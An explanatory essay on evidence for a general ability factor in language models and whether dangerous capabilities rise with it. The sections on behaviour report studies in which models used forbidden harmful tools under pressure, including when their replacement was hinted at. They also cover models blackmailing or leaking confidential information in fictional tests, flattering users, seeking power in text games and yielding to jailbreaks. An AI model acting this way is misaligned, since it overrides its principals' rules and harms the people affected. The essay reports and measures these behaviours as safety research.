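*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind and covered 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained the scores best: comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", which means predicting the next word of a text. The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. But the fit was poor, which is unsurprising with so few models. It scored 0.26 on a common measure of misfit, where 0.10 is usually the highest acceptable value.

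Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions, may partly explain why language modelling separated from reasoning. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A model that has learned to answer questions may be worse at predicting how a tweet continues. These correlations suggest that a developer can improve one ability while making another worse, although Burnell and colleagues compared existing models and didn't tune any themselves.

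*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) studied a much larger set of models. Ilić and Gignac took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and removed near copies to leave 591. They picked 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the scores didn't group into those four abilities. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor combined knowledge with reading and writing.

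Newer studies have found even stronger general factors. When Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative work and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. This factor remained after the researchers removed the variation that fluid reasoning could explain, so creative tasks may draw on a shared ability separate from reasoning. Or the reasoning scores may have captured only part of the models' general ability, and the remaining factor may reflect the part they missed.

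The later studies probably found one factor instead of three largely because they used different tests. They left out raw next-word prediction, so they could not find a factor for it.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures of ability, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. The structure in which each benchmark measures an unrelated ability fit worst, with a misfit of 0.09. A general factor alone had a misfit of 0.06, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark reduced it to 0.05. A more flexible structure reached 0.04, but it predicted held-back answers much less accurately, which suggests it was fitting noise. These results are good evidence for a general factor, and also for abilities specific to particular benchmarks.

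### One number and some "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines 39 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one number, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this number predicts a model's scores on the individual benchmarks very well.

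The same post describes a principal component analysis of the scores. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its listed weights were positive. Half is less than in the other studies, perhaps because these benchmarks include unusual tasks such as understanding videos and running a simulated factory. Even half may be an overestimate, because many scores were missing and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models. This assumes that models which are alike on some tests are alike on others, so it could make abilities seem more correlated than they are.

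A second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using a computer and doing office tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

These are the main results so far:

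| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66%, plus a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | Factor analysis | One factor with 81.5% |
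| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Factor analysis of single questions | General factor, plus one for each benchmark |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in the index from 2023 or later | Principal components | First component with about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |

Small differences between the percentages mean little, because the methods differ and a principal component also includes variation that is specific to single tests.

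Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce results like these. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo fit the contingent world. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, just as Spearman's table of correlations fits both his theory and Thomson's.

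Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. I think this evidence is very weak, because the second component shows only the differences that remain after removing the general one. Training Claude to write code may have improved its mathematics a good deal, but less than training on mathematics itself improved OpenAI's models.

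### A very mixed class

A general factor in models may mean less than one in people, because models differ in scale far more than human brains do. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), a difference of about 1,300 times.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that both improve with scale. A model's level of each ability is its scale plus some noise, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated between the two abilities. If the variance of scale among the models is *V*, the correlation between the abilities is:

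*V* ÷ (*V* + 1)

In a very mixed group, where *V* is 9, the correlation is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. In a group of similar models, where *V* is 0.25, it is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. With five such abilities, the first principal component would capture 92% of the variation in the mixed group and 36% in the similar group. The abilities have the same relationship to scale in both groups, so these differences come only from which models the researcher chose to compare.

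Among children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because older children know more words and have bigger feet. The correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age, but most factor studies of language models make no similar adjustment.

Scale is not the only thing that can make models' abilities rise together:

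- Models learn from much of the same text. A developer who adds more of the web to the training data adds chemistry, law and computer code all at once.
- Companies design each model to be better than the last. In Krakauer's data, the release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark.
- Companies know which benchmarks their customers look at. A rich company can work on all of them, even if each needs separate work.

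Many models are also closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the public leaderboard they used are altered versions or mixtures of a small number of original models. A sample of 4,000 such models, like a sample of 4,000 people from a few large families, contains much less information than its size suggests. It is somewhat reassuring that Ilić and Gignac got similar results whether they kept 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models, but they removed related models mainly by looking for similar names, which is a crude method.

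The general factor is still real. In the example with two abilities, building a bigger model improves both. But we can't infer from a correlation of 0.9 whether the abilities have anything in common besides improving with scale.

### Did the general factor shrink?

Krakauer claims that the general factor in language models rose and then fell. He divided models into four periods and looked at their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

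| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In his view, the factor was strongest when every company was improving its models the same way, with bigger networks and more data. It weakened as companies began to specialise, especially after reasoning models appeared, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long series of steps before answering.

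The 64% figure can't support this claim because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variation on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result for the last period, and he calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. He could test two earlier periods against randomly shuffled scores, and in both he found a significant first component but no significant second one.

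The earlier fall is slightly better evidence. When a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, is included, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Each period is short, so general progress over time can't explain much of the difference. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models get closer to full marks, their scores have less room to differ, and a narrower range of ability lowers correlations even if no model has specialised. Fourteen models are too few to tell whether the fall came from specialisation or from this narrower range.

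Krakauer also argues that improving one ability weakens others. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. However, removing the first component produces negative correlations almost automatically. It is like subtracting each pupil's average mark from all their marks. If a pupil's French mark is above their average, some other mark must be below it. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation between the remaining scores should be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25, whether or not there is any real trade-off.

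The correlations varied between pairs. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with coding (0.53). This pattern looks like the clusters that Thurstone found in human tests, although it again comes from only 19 models.

To account for progress over time, he estimated how much scores on each benchmark had risen from year to year, then measured how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The first component captured 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So the general factor isn't just a result of comparing old models with new ones.

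### Separating scale from ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate scale from ability in 4,395 models. The tests were 19 types of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking things as people swap them.

The average correlation between scores on different puzzle types was 0.64. Kearns then estimated how scores on each type rise with the number of parameters, and measured how far each model scored above or below what its size predicted. The average correlation between these differences was lower, at 0.48, so much of the tendency for abilities to go together remains among models of the same size.

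Parameter count is only one part of scale, however. Two models with seven billion parameters each may have trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will tend to do better on most puzzles. Adjusting for training data as well might reduce the correlation further.

Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", which has two steps:

ability = weight × logarithm of size + a part that size doesn't explain

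score = loadings × abilities + error

An ordinary factor analysis has only the second step. It estimates the abilities from the scores alone, so one of the abilities it finds may actually be size. The structured model includes size and lets it affect each ability by a different amount.

Before applying these equations, Kearns also transformed the scores so that they would rise in a straight line as models grow. Untransformed test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, improving little at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near full marks. They also start above zero, since a model can get half the answers right on a two-choice test by guessing.

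These are the largest factors with and without each change, as shares of the variation that the puzzles have in common:

| Scores adjusted for the S-shaped curve? | Size included? | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and disappears once the model takes size into account, but the table doesn't support this. The dominant factor had already broken up when Kearns adjusted for the S-shaped curve, and including size then changed the shares by only one percentage point. Including size did improve the measures of fit that penalise complexity, but a better fit doesn't show that size broke up the dominant factor.

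The three new factors are also less separate than they seem. All of them rise with model size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in each. They also look rather like levels of difficulty. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and reading tables and starts to rise in small models, while the third covers puzzles with many steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Children learn to add before they can manage fractions, but we wouldn't conclude that the two need separate talents. A general factor could easily sit above all three, as g does in Carroll's arrangement of human abilities.

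Kearns also checked whether the abilities could predict new results, leaving out each type of puzzle in turn and estimating the abilities from the other 18 types. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing type to work out how it relates to those abilities, and predicted the top 20% from that relationship.

| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
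| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle type. But the structured model predicted performance better than size alone on all 19 types. A language model's results on other puzzles predict its performance much better than its size does, so something besides the number of parameters must link its performance across puzzles.

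### Achievement or intelligence?

A pupil who studied hard for every exam may get the same marks as a gifted one who hardly studied. Psychologists therefore distinguish achievement, what someone has mastered through teaching and practice, from intelligence, which includes dealing with problems that are new to them. This resembles the distinction between skill and learning ability.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they didn't know whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued elsewhere that a test measures an AI system's intelligence only if the task is new to the system, which outsiders usually can't check.

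Differences in achievement alone could produce a strong general factor. If some models have trained on much more of everything than others, they will do better on every test, even if no model is better at learning. Pupils of the same age in the same country have usually had similar amounts of schooling, but one language model may have trained on a hundred times as much text as another.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models neuropsychological tests, which are less like school exams than most benchmarks. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks, which is some evidence that the general factor extends beyond material that models have studied. But scores on the picture version of Raven's Matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The models may have had trouble seeing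 the pictures rather than working out the patterns. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

### Is it a natural category?

General intelligence in language models is a natural category only if their abilities correlate, the correlations have a single cause, and that cause predicts abilities nobody has tested yet.

Language models' abilities clearly correlate. Krakauer calculated 28 correlations between eight well-known benchmarks, and all were positive, with an average of 0.82. Some correlations are weak, such as one of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, but that figure comes from very few models.

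The evidence for a single cause is incomplete, though scale is certainly one cause. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Anil and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters, on 27 benchmarks. The larger versions did better, but the gains varied by test. In a much larger sample, Hardy and colleagues found that the link between size and the general factor was very consistent across kinds of models. They also found that gains from scale on one benchmark can come with worse performance on another.

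But the number of parameters explains only part of the general factor, about a quarter in Ilić and Gignac's sample. Nobody has shown that the rest has one cause rather than several, such as better training data, better training methods and bigger budgets. Even if scale explained all of it, scale might improve many separate abilities without the model having any general capacity.

The Epoch index predicts models' scores on benchmarks well, but those benchmarks are already part of the index. Kearns could predict the best models' scores on one type of puzzle from their scores on other types, but first had to see how weaker models did on that type. Developers have much less evidence for predicting an ability that no model has ever been tested on.

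Epoch AI suggests a better check, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so it is hard to be sure that any ability is unusual for them.

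## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general ability?

Developers would most like to predict the abilities that could cause severe harm. If those abilities rise with the general factor, a model's scores in mathematics and coding give some warning of what it knows about pathogens. Otherwise, dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

Hazardous knowledge has risen with general ability about as reliably as knowledge of ordinary subjects has. Willingness to do harm has a weaker and less consistent link with general ability. Skill at attacking computer systems has recently risen faster than its earlier trend, though perhaps no faster than skill at writing software.

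### How to correlate a danger with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a simple method for checking this. They were worried about benchmarks that companies cite as evidence of safety. If a bigger model does better on such a benchmark only because it is better at everything, the company can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The same calculation shows whether a danger grows with ability. It has four steps:

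1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions, common sense and other subjects.
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component and use it to give each model a single "capabilities score". Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama 2 7B scored −1.86 and the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
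4. Give the same models a safety test, and calculate the rank correlation between their results and their capabilities scores.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. For *n* models without ties, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank in the same order on both measures, except that the second and third swap places. Those two models are each one rank off, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Ranks suit test scores because they aren't affected by the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow.

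### Hazardous knowledge

To measure hazardous knowledge, Ren and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cyber security whose answers could help someone cause harm. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, which makes the correlations in their paper negative. With the signs reversed, a positive figure means that more capable models know more:

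| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with computation used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cyber security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These figures are high, but about what we would expect from any benchmark. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. That figure is slightly inflated because the ordinary benchmarks help make up the component. In these models, hazardous biology was no more separate from general ability than medicine or arithmetic was.

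Ren and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for their correlations. With 26 models, the 95% interval for biology would run from roughly 0.73 to 0.95 if the models were independent, but it should be wider because several come from the same families. The biggest models also have hundreds of times as many parameters as the smallest, which inflates these correlations just as it inflates the general factor. General scores would be much less helpful than these correlations suggest for guessing which of two leading models knows more about pathogens.

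The results are also dated, since they cover only models from 2024 and earlier. The two newer panels of models discussed below were tested on behaviour, so they can't update the figures for knowledge.

A correlation of 0.88 does not show that a model must learn hazardous biology to become generally capable. Finding out whether developers can keep that knowledge out of a model requires experiments that remove it.

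### What a model can do and what it will do

A model that knows a lot about pathogens is much less dangerous if it refuses to share the knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that behaviour was less closely tied to ability than knowledge was. In this table, a positive figure means that more capable models behaved worse:

| Behaviour | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Repeating the answer a user prefers | 0.67 |
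| Breaking ethical rules in text adventure games | 0.53 |
| Seeking power in the same games | 0.46 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Giving biased answers, on three tests | −0.33 to 0.37 |

More capable models, by contrast, did much better on a test of recognising everyday moral considerations, with a correlation of 0.82. So the models that knew most about ethics were also the most likely to flatter their users. Knowing what is right is a capability, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will tend to do it.

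Tests of behaviour can easily measure ability by accident. A model may behave safely in a test because it tends to avoid harm or because it lacks the ability to cause it. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity in *PropensityBench* by giving models a dangerous tool that anyone could use.

The researchers put 12 models in simulated jobs involving biology, chemistry, cyber security or an AI's ability to copy and protect itself. In each job, the model had two tools for the task. The instructions forbade one of them and explained the harm it would do. The model had to gather information before using the permitted tool, but not the forbidden one. The permitted tool always failed, with an error message that pointed to a fault elsewhere in the system. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages that put the model under growing pressure, for example by bringing a deadline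 closer or hinting that the company might replace it. They built 979 scenarios and ran each with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it ever used the forbidden tool.

Scores averaged 46.9% and ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the scores.

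Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on the LMArena website. They found a correlation of about 0.10 and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. The paper doesn't report a confidence interval, but the usual formula gives a range from about −0.50 to 0.64, which allows for a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Even the sign is unclear, because the text describes a correlation with safe behaviour, while the figure it refers to plots harmful choices.

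LMArena ratings are also a noisy measure of capability, and noise makes any true relationship look weaker. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between ratings from the same website and their own capabilities score.

Individual models are better evidence against a tight link between ability and propensity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both leading commercial models, but they scored at opposite ends of the table. Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model, scored 75.2%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro. So highly capable models can have very different propensities, even if we can't say how the two are related on average.

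Propensity isn't a single quantity either. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in only 3.7% of tests, one of the lowest rates, but under pressure it did so in 77.8%, the second highest. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving the warnings in place, raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. The models' scores with and without pressure correlate at about 0.68, so a model's behaviour without pressure helps predict its behaviour under pressure but isn't safe to rely on.

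### A larger panel

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) started with 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and later added newer ones. The researchers measured capability by combining a test of general knowledge with a test of graduate-level science. In one test of behaviour, they put models in fictional stories where the models could blackmail somebody or leak confidential information, and counted how often they did neither. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. In another test, models received harmful requests that used well-known jailbreaks.

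Here a positive correlation means that more capable models behaved better. The 95% intervals are in brackets where the paper states them:

| | Original models | Original and newer models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (−0.85 to 0.09), 21 models | −0.16 (−0.54 to 0.22), 40 models | 0.27 (−0.25 to 0.78) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08, 21 models | 0.34 (0.03 to 0.60), 41 models | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.69) |

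The first row doesn't establish that smarter models used to behave worse or that this problem has faded. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the change includes zero. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was 0.07. Wang and colleagues chose those models after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. Nobody knows whether more capable models blackmail more often, less often, or about as often as less capable ones.

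Their own results show that small panels of models can mislead. Across seven models, two of the safety tests seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

The jailbreak result is firmer, since its interval on the larger panel stays above zero. It is also the opposite of the 2024 finding, in which jailbreaks worked slightly more often on more capable models. Companies may have got better at training their strongest models to refuse, but the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and different jailbreaks.

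A model's behaviour may depend more on which company made it than on how capable it is. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.3 and o3-mini had similar capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 19%, 70% and 99% of decisions. More capable models tended to behave better among Anthropic's five models and OpenAI's eight (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59), but worse among Qwen's five and Mistral's four (−0.90 and −1.00). Correlations from four or five models are very unreliable, but we would expect differences like these if behaviour depends mostly on what each company does in training.

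Wang and colleagues also ran AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on this measure and had the second-lowest score on the graduate-level science test. Yet it used the forbidden tool in 66.5% of the *PropensityBench* tests. It may have seemed safe on AgentHarm partly because it wasn't capable enough to complete the harmful tasks, and a more capable successor with the same propensities would look much worse.

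### Cyber skill above its trend

Among dangerous capabilities, skill at attacking computer systems has the best record of measurements over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The newer rate amounts to a nearly sixfold increase over a year, compared with a nearly threefold increase at the older rate.

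Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI thinks it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges in the latest tests. It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network attack in 3 of 10. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

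The best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability stayed close to its trend in 2026. If cyber skill jumped while general ability did not, the two must be at least partly separate.

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview probably improved at much more than cyber security. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues from Anthropic's measurements of its models on Epoch's index that the company made as much general progress in two months as would normally take half a year. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), reports that progress became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the calculation. A company can improve greatly on its own earlier models without raising the industry's best score by much.

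A general index is also poor at detecting a jump in a few abilities. If a model gains 20 points on four of 39 benchmarks and nothing on the rest, its simple average rises by only about 2 points. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but most of its benchmarks have little to do with computer security.

Skill at writing software may be a fairer comparison for cyber skill. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that this length had doubled about every 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024, according to Help Net Security. AISI's figure for cyber tasks was 4.7 months. On this evidence, cyber skill was improving about as fast as coding skill before the two new models arrived.

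Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, as reported secondhand, supports the same view. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, training the model to program better also made it better at hacking. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. Programming and security also overlap, because anyone who is good at finding mistakes in code has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

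Others think the model's abilities were less of a by-product. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about language models, who argued that Mythos was no better at biology than its predecessor and was "tuned to particular things". thezvi accepts that Mythos didn't improve on every test but thinks it was substantially closer to general intelligence.

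Both could be right about the facts. Anthropic may have concentrated on coding, and cyber skill may have risen with it while biology did not. Each dangerous capability would then rise with the useful skill closest to it. A single general score would miss much of this, and a developer who wanted to anticipate cyber risks would do better to watch coding scores.

Two companies passed AISI's trend at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics' argument that there is less reason to worry about Mythos because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That match is also a reason to doubt that the jump came from something peculiar to how Anthropic trained one model.

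### One model, several thresholds

Developers also judge a model against a separate threshold for each danger, meaning a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. The system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyber security in different sections. The third-party notes on the card summarise the main judgements:

| Danger | Judgement on Mythos Preview |
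|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Probably over the threshold |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Below the threshold |
| Automating AI research | Below the threshold, but with less confidence than ever before |

Even a model with only one underlying ability would cross the thresholds at different times, because each is at a different level. In the same way, a child may be tall enough for one fairground ride and too short for another. The mixture of verdicts therefore doesn't prove that these are separate abilities.

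To find out whether the abilities are separate, we would need to know how much each one changed between the same two models. System cards include some of this information. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released together in June 2026, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. If biology scores had barely changed between the same models, that would be good evidence that the abilities are separate, provided the biology tests were hard enough to leave room for improvement.

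Thresholds depend on judgement as well as tests, and the two can lead to different conclusions. According to the notes, Mythos Preview reached the top of every automated test of AI research. It made one piece of software run 399 times as fast and sped up the training of a language model 52-fold. But only one of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed inside the company thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. A researcher's job includes things that a short test leaves out, such as deciding what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong.

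A product can also be less dangerous than its general ability would suggest. When Fable 5's classifiers detect that someone is using it for cyber work, Fable 5 passes the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8. It therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, although it is a stronger model in general. The classifiers limit what users can get from the product but don't remove any ability from the model, so the protection lasts only as long as they work.

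### From test scores to the laboratory

A model makes people more dangerous only if it helps somebody do something they couldn't otherwise have done, which researchers call uplift. Even a perfect correlation between general ability and test scores wouldn't show that more capable models do this.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial to measure directly how much AI models help novices with practical biology. The 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the whole set of core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

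The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. By the usual approximation, AI could have changed the true success rate by anything from a 9-percentage-point decrease to a 6-point increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it doesn't rule out that they nearly doubled a small chance of success, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

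Language models could already answer difficult biology questions at the time, but the practical demands of laboratory work may have limited how much they helped. The work takes steady hands, patience and an eye for when something has gone wrong, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to describe what is in the dish. People with internet access could also look up much of the same information without a model. Uplift depends on how much a model's knowledge adds for a person who has other sources and limited skill, which an exam of that knowledge doesn't measure.

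The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Better models might diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, or they might explain each step more clearly without improving the novice's manual skill. One trial with one generation of models can't show whether uplift rises with general ability. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would show this, especially with more participants or an easier outcome, since only nine of the 153 participants achieved this one.

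## Does training in one field bring skill in others?

Unlike correlations, which only compare finished models, a transfer experiment changes one model's training. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then give both the original and the copy a coding test. If the copy writes better programs, the extra training caused the improvement, since the two were identical before it.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

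Long before anyone could run such experiments on language models, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far skills spread from one field to others. They debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Foom is much more plausible if one improvement can raise many abilities at once. They argued mostly on a blog in late 2008 and then in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

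Hanson doubted that training in one field could bring skill in others. He writes in *Irreducible Detail* that the key to being smart is having "many not-fully-general tools". Codebreakers, for example, have no trick that breaks every code, so they have to know a lot about particular codes and their weaknesses. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and that we shouldn't expect intelligence to be different.

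Hanson, talking to Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, borrowed an idea from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who arranged knowledge from the abstract to the specific. The manager of a coal-fired power station uses some physics that applies everywhere, and a lot of knowledge about that station's pipes and staff that is useless anywhere else. Hanson thinks useful knowledge is mostly specific. He accepts that people's mental abilities correlate, and suggests that some people may have faster brains, bigger brains or better modules.

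Yudkowsky replied that the human brain has regions for vision and for controlling movement but none for designing cars, yet people design them. He saw further support in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), points out that the program used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go, reached a superhuman level in three days, and was stronger than every earlier version. Hanson answered that programmers had found one more simple general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists, and that a system as broad as a person would still need complicated combinations of many tools.

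AlphaGo Zero shows that a developer may need very little knowledge of a field to build a program that is expert in it. But three days of training on Go made the program no better at anything else, so it isn't evidence that skill in one field transfers to others.

Language models are harder to fit into either view. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo said that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and enormous amounts of computation to beat all sorts of specialised algorithms. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. But he also described it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, which sounds rather like Hanson's collection of tools. In *Foom Update*, from 2022, Hanson agreed that simple designs had performed impressively on a very wide range of tasks, but he considered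 this only weak evidence about much more advanced AI.

Later attempts to score the debate haven't settled it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though several commenters dispute that verdict. It gives Yudkowsky the point about Cyc, a project to write out everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, which Hanson had admired and modern language models don't need.

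The broad abilities of language models fit either view, since their training text covers nearly every field. Further training in a single field is a better test, because if Hanson is right, the benefits should mostly stay in that field.

### Practice in people

Nineteenth-century schoolmasters defended Latin and geometry as training for the mind in general. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea by having people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The participants improved a lot at this but much less at estimating the areas of figures of other shapes and sizes. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements. In 1924 he reported on the progress of more than 8,000 high-school pupils over a year. The subjects they took made little difference to their gains on tests of general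 thinking, and Latin gave no special advantage.

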